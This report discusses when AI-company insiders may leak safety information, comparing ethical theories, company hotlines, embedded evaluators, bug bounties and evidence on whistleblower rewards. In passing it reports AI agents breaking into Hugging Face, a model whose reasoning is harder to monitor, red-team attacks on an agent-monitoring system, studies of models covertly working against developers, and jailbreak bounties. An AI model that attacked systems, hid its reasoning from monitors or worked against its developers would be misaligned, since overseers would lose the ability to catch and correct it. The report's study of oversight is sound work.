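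In the fourth principle, the signatories concede that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they argue, employees should remain free to go to the public. Once the process exists, publication becomes a fallback, and an employee could still publish if the process failed.

The letter sets a demanding standard for an adequate process. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline, but a hotline that goes only to the company would not reach a regulator or an independent expert. SB 53 has since given some staff in California a way to report concerns to their directors and the attorney general, but no protected way to reach an independent organisation. By the letter's standard, they could therefore argue that they are still free to publish.

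Confidential channels also don't supply the public good by themselves, because the public learns of the danger only if a recipient acts or speaks. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, raises a similar problem about intelligence agencies, where overseers who must keep the same secrets become another group that nobody watches. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports a nearly opposite view from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private outside groups. Bullock added that this did not make OpenAI's October dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts.

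### Loyalty, harm and complicity

A leak can benefit the public and still wrong somebody. In "Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility" (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok identified three elements in whistleblowing, each with its own obligations. Whistleblowers dissent, so they should make sure their facts are accurate and speaking will serve the public. They breach loyalty to colleagues, so they should try internal routes first unless there is no time or the people in charge can't be trusted. They accuse particular people, who deserve fairness. Bok preferred accusers to give their names, though she recognised that anonymity may be the only safe course.

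Bok also thought a whistleblower must warn of a specific danger that is present or close. By that standard, Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction was closer to prophecy than to whistleblowing. The two OpenAI employees who told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models made the kind of specific complaint she had in mind.

Richard De George, another American philosopher, was more concerned with preventing harm. He developed his conditions in an essay on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. As Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them, employees may go public about a product's safety if

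- the product will do serious and considerable harm,
- they have told their superiors, and
- they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition,

- they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong, and
- there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

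De George later relaxed the last condition. His 1990 version, which *The De George Criteria* summarises for engineering students, requires only a reasonable chance of success.

These conditions leave out what the insider stands to lose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of whether an act that so often ends in dismissal, or even prison, can be a duty. If these losses are what make the act optional, an insider has less excuse for staying silent when other people share them.

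Michael Davis thinks the standard theory, best known in De George's version, fits few real whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he points out that they usually suffer heavily for speaking out, often fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes come forward when there is no harm left to prevent. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Boisjoly testified about the decision after the shuttle had broken apart, killing its crew.

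Davis bases the duty on complicity. Employees must reveal what they learned through their work if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that their organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak. They don't need to show that speaking will succeed. His theory fits the leaked OpenAI e-mails better than De George's does, because the Hugging Face attack was over by the time the public read them.

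Davis's theory is less helpful to people in danger. An employee can escape complicity by resigning, but the model remains just as dangerous. Eight of the 13 "Right to Warn" signatories had already left their companies, so they were no longer contributing to any wrong there. Davis could call their warning admirable, but he would have trouble explaining why they had to give it.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes the unauthorised release of state secrets as a form of "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if the leaker keeps it within limits and reveals something the public ought to know and discuss. By that standard, an AI insider could usually justify publishing the fact of a failure and some evidence, but rarely the prompts.

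### The leak about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra showed less of its thinking. This article is a good test of De George's conditions. Suppose its unidentified source was an OpenAI employee who feared that monitors would no longer catch misbehaving agents.

The harm could be serious, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only seven weeks earlier. But hidden reasoning in a model causes harm only indirectly, by making other failures harder to catch, and De George gives no rule for how likely a harm must be.

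Staff had already taken the issue to their superiors. In a post that The Indian Express reproduces, Tomek Korbak says he had been raising it for months, and Mikita Balesni says he had discussed it with a board member. If someone else was the source, De George's wording suggests that she should have taken the same steps herself. Doing so would probably have told the board nothing new, and it would have made her a suspect.

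It is also unclear whether the internal channels had failed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni understood senior people at OpenAI to support his work on keeping models monitorable. OpenAI released the model anyway. An insider can get a sympathetic hearing but no change, and De George doesn't say whether that counts as satisfaction.

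Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI's own paper on Astra describes the model as harder to monitor, so good evidence of the problem existed. Internal versions of those results could have convinced an impartial observer that the problem was real, though not necessarily that releasing the model was wrong.

The last condition for a duty to publish was not met, at least in its original form. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the article appeared, and Korbak and colleagues say the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. Under the 1990 wording, a source who expected the news to delay the release might have had a reasonable chance of success, and so perhaps a duty to publish.

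Whether the leak was permissible therefore depends on how likely the harm was and whether a channel has failed if it produces support but no action. Reasonable people could disagree about both. De George also leaves out the harm a disclosure can do. The article may have shown rivals that a less readable design makes a model stronger, which could encourage them to copy it. A leaker could meet all five conditions and still speed up the race she was worried about.

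### Why institutions tolerate some leaks

In "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013), the law professor David Pozen asked why the US government condemned leaks so strongly but had brought only about a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in its history. Part of his answer is that leaks help the officials who complain about them. Officials often plant stories by giving reporters information anonymously with their superiors' approval. If the government punished every real leak, readers would recognise the remaining anonymous stories as plants and stop believing them. Tolerating some leaks also reassures Congress and the press that secrecy has limits, which reduces the pressure for stricter oversight.

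An AI company may have similar reasons to tolerate some leaks, since it also briefs reporters and wants to avoid regulation. But it can punish a suspected leaker far more easily than a government can. A prosecutor has to prove a crime to a jury, while OpenAI dismissed three researchers without giving them written reasons.

Pozen's account explains how institutions behave, but it doesn't show that they tolerate the right leaks. A company may ignore a leak that flatters its technology but search employees' phones after one about a concealed danger. The public therefore can't rely on companies' tolerance of leaks to get the information it most needs.

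### Sharing the leaker's cost

Governments usually fund public goods through taxes, and they could do the same for leaks by offering a public prize for evidence of danger. Charities already pay part of the cost. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* compares three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants to AI insiders. AIWI promotes whistleblowing, so it has an interest in making support look available.

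| Organisation | Whom it helps | Pays outside lawyers | Pays for living costs, security and counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | AI insiders and their supporters, for US legal costs | Yes | No |
| Psst | Workers at technology and AI companies worldwide | To a limited extent | Yes |
| The Signals Network | Whistleblowers in technology, health care, business and government worldwide | Yes | Yes, but not long-term living costs |

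According to AIWI's *LASST*, LASST's fund can pay for advice before a disclosure as well as for a later lawsuit, and whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need. The fund may no longer be operating, since Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists it as inactive.

AIWI estimates legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000. With the 60% chance of retaliation used earlier, the higher figure adds $120,000 to the insider's expected loss of $1.2 million. A grant that paid every legal bill would remove only that $120,000, but it could still matter a lot because an insider without savings may be unable to start a case at all.

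The organisations also say they won't support illegal activity or the disclosure of illegally obtained information. A tester obtains the results of her own work legally, but giving them to a newspaper may still break her contract or trade-secret law. She would need to ask a lawyer whether a fund would support her before she leaks anything.

Psst runs a deposit service called the Safe, where workers can leave their concerns. Psst may match these with similar ones so that several people can disclose together. The law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed such arrangements in 2012 and called them "information escrows". Escrows could help with the volunteer's dilemma, because an employee no longer has to choose between going first and hoping a colleague will. But she may wait for a match while the dangerous model keeps running, and if only three people know of a failure, the company can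 suspect all three.

An insider may also be unsure whether she has found a danger. Ganz and Koch explain that AIWI's Third Opinion service lets her put questions anonymously to independent experts whom she and AIWI choose together. She must ask without revealing confidential information, so an expert could tell her whether a kind of test result is normally alarming, but could not check her results. If she is still worried afterwards, AIWI helps her find lawyers and funding. A good answer might keep her from losing her job over a false alarm, so the service is useful even to people who think insiders leak too much.

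Private donors can also offer prizes. In 2015 WikiLeaks asked the public to pledge $100,000 for the secret text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Pooling pledges from many people who want the same information is a direct attempt to buy a public good. The fundraising worked partly because donors knew the text existed. They would find it harder to price a safety failure they had never heard of, and advertising for confidential files could expose them to lawsuits.

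Other prizes go to people who have already spoken out. The Ridenhour Prize for Truth-Telling, an American award for whistleblowers, comes with $10,000. Nobody could easily accuse its donors of buying a leak, but an insider can't count on winning it, and the money would replace only half a percent of a $2 million loss.

Coworkers could insure one another instead. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If those 394 people had agreed to split a $2 million loss suffered by one of them, each would have owed about $5,100. The company might see joining such a pool as disloyal, and the members would need to agree beforehand on which disclosures to cover.

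## The case for keeping safety information in authorised channels

If OpenAI's staff agreed to insure one another against losses from leaking, the company could fairly accuse them of planning to break confidentiality promises their colleagues rely on. Defenders of authorised channels think safety work depends on those promises. They want insiders to be able to get a danger fixed without exposing the confidential information surrounding it.

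### What confidentiality protects

Safety staff do much of their work by criticising one another in writing. An engineer who thinks a monitor is useless should be able to write that to the people who built it. If she expects a newspaper to print the message, she may soften it, say it aloud or keep it to herself. That deprives the company of the criticism and later investigators of a record. OpenAI's research leaders made a similar argument in a statement on 9 October 2026, which Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that staff debated safety every day, often in "highly critical" terms, and that the company would go on forgiving good-faith mistakes.

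Leaks can shut down discussion inside a company, as they did at Meta, though that case did not concern safety. In early 2025, after remarks from its staff meetings repeatedly reached the press, Meta told employees that it would skip questions that might cause trouble if the answers leaked. Weeks later, it dismissed about 20 people for leaking and said its ban on leaks applied regardless of intent, The Verge reported.

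A company that fears leaks also has a reason to let fewer people see each document. Suppose 500 people can read a document and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 39%. Limiting access to 20 people lowers the chance to 2%, but the other 480 can no longer spot mistakes in the document.

Staff may also keep quiet because they fear their employer. In their letter, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said that such abrupt terminations were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They and OpenAI agree that safety work needs candour but disagree about what threatens it. It is unclear whether leaks, which make people wary of their colleagues, silence more staff than searches of employees' phones, which make them wary of management.

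The risk of theft is a less disputed reason to keep safety information in authorised channels. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Prompts that produce weapons instructions are also valuable to attackers. Each outside organisation that holds such material is another place to steal it from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an insider usually doesn't need to hand over weights or prompts to show that managers ignored a warning.

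Partial documents can also mislead. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If somebody had leaked their notes halfway through, readers might have concluded that OpenAI was careless, although a careless company would be less likely to invite such an attack. The leak would also have shown attackers the vulnerabilities before engineers could fix them. Because companies also publish selectively, these risks are a good reason to show the whole file to someone independent rather than withhold it from everyone.

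Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore proposes giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish their evidence and conclusions. A company would be foolish to agree to this if it expected the evaluators to leak confidential information.

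The public could lose a lot if companies stopped giving outside evaluators access to models during development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluation services, but its point about timing is correct.

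The confidentiality argument is weakest when a fact is both a trade secret and a warning. Information about GPT-6 Astra's less readable reasoning was valuable to OpenAI's competitors and to anyone worried about monitoring. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, such overlaps have led to disputes and redactions. If the company alone decides which facts are too sensitive to share, it can use the same rule to protect its reputation as well as its customers.

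### Hotlines, board committees and government offices

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024, five months after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy describes an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers, found that only OpenAI, out of seven companies, had published its full policy. The other six included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

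Anthropic has a separate process for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The version that took effect in October 2024 let staff report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy. Reports about that officer could go to a board member. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

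Google and Meta have codes of conduct that ban retaliation and direct staff to managers or a company helpline. As listed companies, they must also let employees complain anonymously to the board's audit committee, but this requirement covers only accounting and auditing. xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to the relevant government agencies. An agency is more independent than a company helpline, but a worrying test result may not count as an imminent threat.

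A board committee has more power than a hotline because it can overrule executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September, when the company made it an independent oversight body. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, but Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, leads it. Executives on such a council may understand the technology well, but they may also have approved the decision an insider wants to challenge.

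Companies write their own incident reports to government, even though they can't choose who reads them. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents too. An insider's report could therefore make officials ask why the company had sent none. The public might still never learn which company it was, because the annual incident summaries that the office must publish from January 2027 will be anonymised.

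### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they could observe models during training, follow deployment decisions, speak directly to employees and report incidents. The company conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

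Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to Koch and his co-authors. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", and each company picks its own auditor.

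Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the accord.

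The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Contact with staff | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | METR, except for narrow redactions that it can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch it | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo has told OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
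| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved researchers | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture from METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic has said it may expand those rights after the review.

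OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

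It is harder to call Goodfire an assessor at all, because it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

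Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack to see what staff were telling one another. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

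Suppose the San Francisco researcher worked at OpenAI and was not on that list. If she approached someone from Apollo over lunch, the evaluator would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her, so she could not stay anonymous. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what she had said. Her discovery about biological weapons would also fall outside the assessments OpenAI has announced, which focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

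An Anthropic employee could talk to METR with the company's encouragement, but no statute would protect her if the company changed its mind.

The evaluators' published work is the best evidence for this approach. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It found that a survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. An authorised reviewer can evidently criticise a company in public and keep its access, at least when the criticism concerns the quality of an argument. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if METR found that executives had hidden an incident.

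OpenAI has also kept working with METR. The Indian Express reports that after his dismissal, Korbak feared the company would use the firings as an excuse to pull back. OpenAI instead agreed to further assessments, though on terms he thinks fall short of what Altman promised.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

Companies pay for some safety information through bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. Some developers also pay for reports of dangerous behaviour in their models. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the safety schemes at three developers.

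| Company | Top reward | What earns it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35,000 | A new jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions | Accepted applicants or invited researchers, who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biological risk | $25,000 | One jailbreak that works on all five of its test questions | Accepted applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement; lasts about three months |
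| Google | $20,000 | The most serious flaws in its most important AI products, such as an agent taking harmful actions | Excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content |

OpenAI also runs a broader scheme for agents that cause harm. It had rewarded only six reports when the post appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems were already robust, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects. To qualify, a flaw must appear in at least half of all attempts. This excludes a flaw that appears in a tenth of attempts, although an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

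Non-disclosure terms make sense when they give engineers time to repair a flaw, but they don't help when the company already knows about the danger and has decided to hide it. The company is then the only buyer for evidence against itself, and it decides what is in scope. A researcher who signed the agreement and saw the company ignore her report could not safely tell anyone else. The schemes are also meant for outsiders, and even Anthropic's top reward is only about 3% of the insider's $1.2 million expected loss in the earlier example.

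### When the accused controls the channel

Critics reply that a company's own channel is least reliable when its leaders are at fault. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring used an authorised channel, but achieved nothing. A hotline would not have helped much if the same executives had decided how to handle the complaint.

A board can overrule executives in principle. OpenAI's board tried to in November 2023 by removing Altman, reportedly because it believed he had misled directors. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer, and he returned. A later investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators. Anyone with damaging information would therefore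 have had to identify herself while Altman ran the company and most of her colleagues supported him.

Koch and his co-authors extend this criticism to the accord, arguing that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. OpenAI's selection of assessors and approved staff partly supports their argument, since a company could keep evaluators away from a particular failure without breaking its agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

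### Independent recipients who keep secrets

Defenders of confidentiality can accept all of this and still oppose leaks. They can argue that these cases went wrong because the company controlled the person who received the report, not because the report was secret. An outsider whom the company could not appoint or dismiss might hear the San Francisco researcher in private, run her prompts and order the company to restrict the model. The prompts would stay secret, and no newspaper would have to judge a technical claim.

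Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish them. It removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes, because the system is meant for honest mistakes. An AI version could collect many reports of near misses, but someone would still need the power to investigate executives who deliberately hid a failure.

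Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But US bank examiners have a legal right to see the records, and a bank can't select them or send them away. METR has neither advantage. In October it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to publish any limits on access, but it can't require them to. A law could give evaluators the same powers as bank examiners, forbid them to reveal trade secrets and protect the employees who talk to them.

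Even legally independent inspectors can grow too close to the companies they inspect. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 as an examiner working inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and the courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The public heard how examiners discussed Goldman among themselves only because she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and gave the recordings to journalists.

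## Do rewards bring more reports, and better ones?

Carmen Segarra made her recordings with no prospect of an award. People who want to pay insiders think money would bring forward more people like her. Those who want to protect insiders but not pay them doubt this, or fear that the extra reports would be worse.

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They argued that no empirical evidence showed incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures, and feared that rewards would invite malicious reports and undermine companies' own channels. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) call the claim about evidence incorrect. They cite a reply by Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, who argued that the American evidence did not support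 the regulators' objections. Spagnolo co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. The regulators overlooked at least one published study, but most of the evidence has appeared since 2014.

### Awards and the number of reports

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined the histories of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, and the SEC exposed 7%.

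To test whether money mattered, Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often bring a *qui tam* suit and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for layers of management and how heavily the government regulates each industry. They considered management layers because employees of a flatter company may see more of what executives do.

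Insiders outside healthcare found it hard to earn anything. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to short its shares and stopped when he realised this broke insider trading rules. A short seller and a newspaper declined to pay for his information, and he ended up with a small consulting contract from a lawyer.

The study includes only 27 employee whistleblowers. It also measures the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed, not how often employees report fraud. If journalists and analysts find healthcare fraud harder to spot than other fraud, employees will account for a larger share of exposed healthcare cases even if rewards don't affect whether they report.

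Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a much larger sample and a better way to isolate the effect of money. They studied 5,138 *qui tam* suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three federal appeals courts made rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn:

- In 1994 one court stopped the Justice Department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined.
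- In 2002 another let whistleblowers claim more than they had alleged in their first complaint.
- In 2007 a third allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss.

Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere over the same years.

The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. Filings did not fall elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their suits to the more generous courts. The effect is modest, but everyone in the sample could already earn a share of the money recovered. The study therefore measures the effect of raising an award, and provides little evidence about introducing one where none exists, as a legislature would have to do for AI safety.

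*Privatizing Plaintiffs* (Nguyen and Perez, 2018) found no such increase. It looked at fraud against Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, where the incentive to sue varies by state. Stronger incentives did not bring more cases or better ones, but cases took longer. The two findings may be compatible, because an effect of 7% is easy to miss in a smaller set of cases. Together they suggest that somewhat increasing an existing award does not bring many new reports.

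### The quality of paid reports

Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous suits made up a smaller share of cases in healthcare, where awards are available, than in other industries. They counted a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. If awards tempted people to make weak accusations, the share should have been larger in healthcare.

Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the quality of suits. After the three rulings, the share of suits that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. The department's investigations also lasted 36.5% longer, which the researchers take as a sign that the new information was more valuable. Longer investigations could instead mean the new cases were harder to understand, but the higher share of settlements is hard to explain if the extra suits were mostly worthless.

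However, fewer than 30% of all the suits ended in a settlement, and Dey and colleagues infer that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Larger awards did not make the typical suit worse, but someone still had to review the weak ones.

Unpaid systems also attract weak reports. Bigus and Momsen (2023), who reviewed the research on whistleblowing rules in Europe and the US, note that protection from retaliation may encourage claims without merit. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation. People who favor protection without awards therefore have to deal with false reports too.

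Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little damage unless a regulator believes them. A company that expects a penalty whether or not it obeys the rules has less reason to obey them. The quality of reports therefore matters less than whether the recipient can tell good ones from bad ones.

### Whether reports deter wrongdoing

Even a true report may not change a company's behaviour, so some economists have measured what companies did after being reported. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, studied Medicare, the US health programme for people over 65 and the disabled. He chose four groups of large, successful *qui tam* cases, covering hundreds of defendants, and measured spending on the treatments that whistleblowers had called fraudulent.

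To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits, he combined similar treatments that the suits didn't affect into a comparison group. Before the suits, spending on the comparison group had followed the same path as spending on the disputed treatments. Afterward, spending on the disputed treatments fell below it. The gap totaled $18.9 billion over five years, net of extra spending on substitutes, while the settlements brought in $1.9 billion. He estimates that the whole *qui tam* system cost federal agencies less than $108.5 million in 2018. He found no evidence of harm to patients in the one group of cases where he checked for it.

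These figures probably overstate the effect of the average suit, because Leder-Luis picked some of the largest successes. The ratio of savings to settlements also varied widely between the four groups. He takes the reward system as given, so he doesn't estimate how many of the same people would have reported without it.

Berger and Lee came closer to testing the effect of a reward law. When the SEC's award programme began in 2011, seventeen states and the District of Columbia already had similar laws, under which a whistleblower could sue over fraud against the state. If a state pension fund held shares in a company, deceiving shareholders might count as such fraud. Berger and Lee compared companies that already faced the threat of whistleblower suits, because these funds held their shares, with companies for which the threat from whistleblowers was new.

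Companies that had not faced the threat before became 12–22% less likely to be committing accounting fraud, relative to the others. Berger and Lee estimated this likelihood with a score based on companies' published accounts. The state laws had a similar effect, which was stronger where whistleblowers could earn more. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* adds that audit fees did not rise significantly.

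The programme apparently deterred fraud even though it was poorly run. Chicago Booth quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found it "often ignores its own rules". But Berger and Lee did not count its costs, and a lower score doesn't prove that there was less fraud. Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in the same law that created the awards, which may explain some of the effect. The best reason to think that money contributed is that the more generous state laws had a stronger effect.

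### Conscience, money and the cost of speaking

At least eight of the 30 famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample (27%) had a financial motive, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. At least ten seemed to have a grudge. Beri and Baker warn that the sample leaves out reports that failed.

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with 26 people who had brought *qui tam* suits against drug makers. All of them stood to gain from suing, yet they most often cited integrity, justice and altruism as their motives. Half reported health problems from the stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Many felt the money did not match what they had sacrificed, according to Bankhead (2010), a news report on the study.

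People have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble, but even an honest answer wouldn't show that money made no difference. Suppose an insider expects to lose $1.2 million by speaking out and values doing right at $1 million. She stays silent. With an expected award of $300,000, she speaks out, because the combined $1.3 million exceeds her expected loss. She can truthfully say that conscience was her main reason, even though she would have stayed silent without the award.

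The economists Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed in a 2009 model that the best policy depends on why people report. Someone who wants to stop a danger cares most about whether the recipient acts, so a regulator can encourage her to report by investigating quickly. Someone who only wants a clear conscience may be satisfied once she has told an official, even if nothing follows. Someone with a grudge wants the company to suffer, so larger penalties will attract more reports from her, including false ones. If most AI insiders want to stop a danger, a regulator might get more reports by employing technical staff who can act on them than by offering larger awards.

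Several studies also measured how often companies retaliate.

| Study | People in the sample | Share who suffered retaliation or harm at work |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud under their own names | 82% lost their job, left under duress or had to take on very different duties |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who brought *qui tam* suits, by their own account in court | 79% |

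All three figures are probably too high for an ordinary report. An employee whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to sue and rarely becomes famous. Some people may have sued only because the company fired them. The 60% chance of retaliation in this report's earlier examples is reasonable for an insider who challenges her company in public or in court, but too high for one who mentions a bad test result to her manager.

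The long-term losses may also be smaller than famous cases suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. For up to ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 (7–9%) lower. They could expect an average award of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years. However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so they would miss a pay cut that didn't make someone move.

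AI insiders have more to lose. With self-reported pay of $557,000, the median Anthropic engineer would lose about $48,000 a year from the same 8.6% fall. An award of $140,000 would cover that loss for less than three years, or replace only 7% of a $2 million loss in equity. Most whistleblowers don't receive the average award, because most suits never reach a settlement.

### Experiments on whether money weakens duty

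An award could lower M, the value an insider puts on doing right, by making a moral act feel like a sale. This is hard to test with court records because they leave out people who kept quiet. In a laboratory, researchers can watch everyone who sees the wrongdoing and change only the payment.

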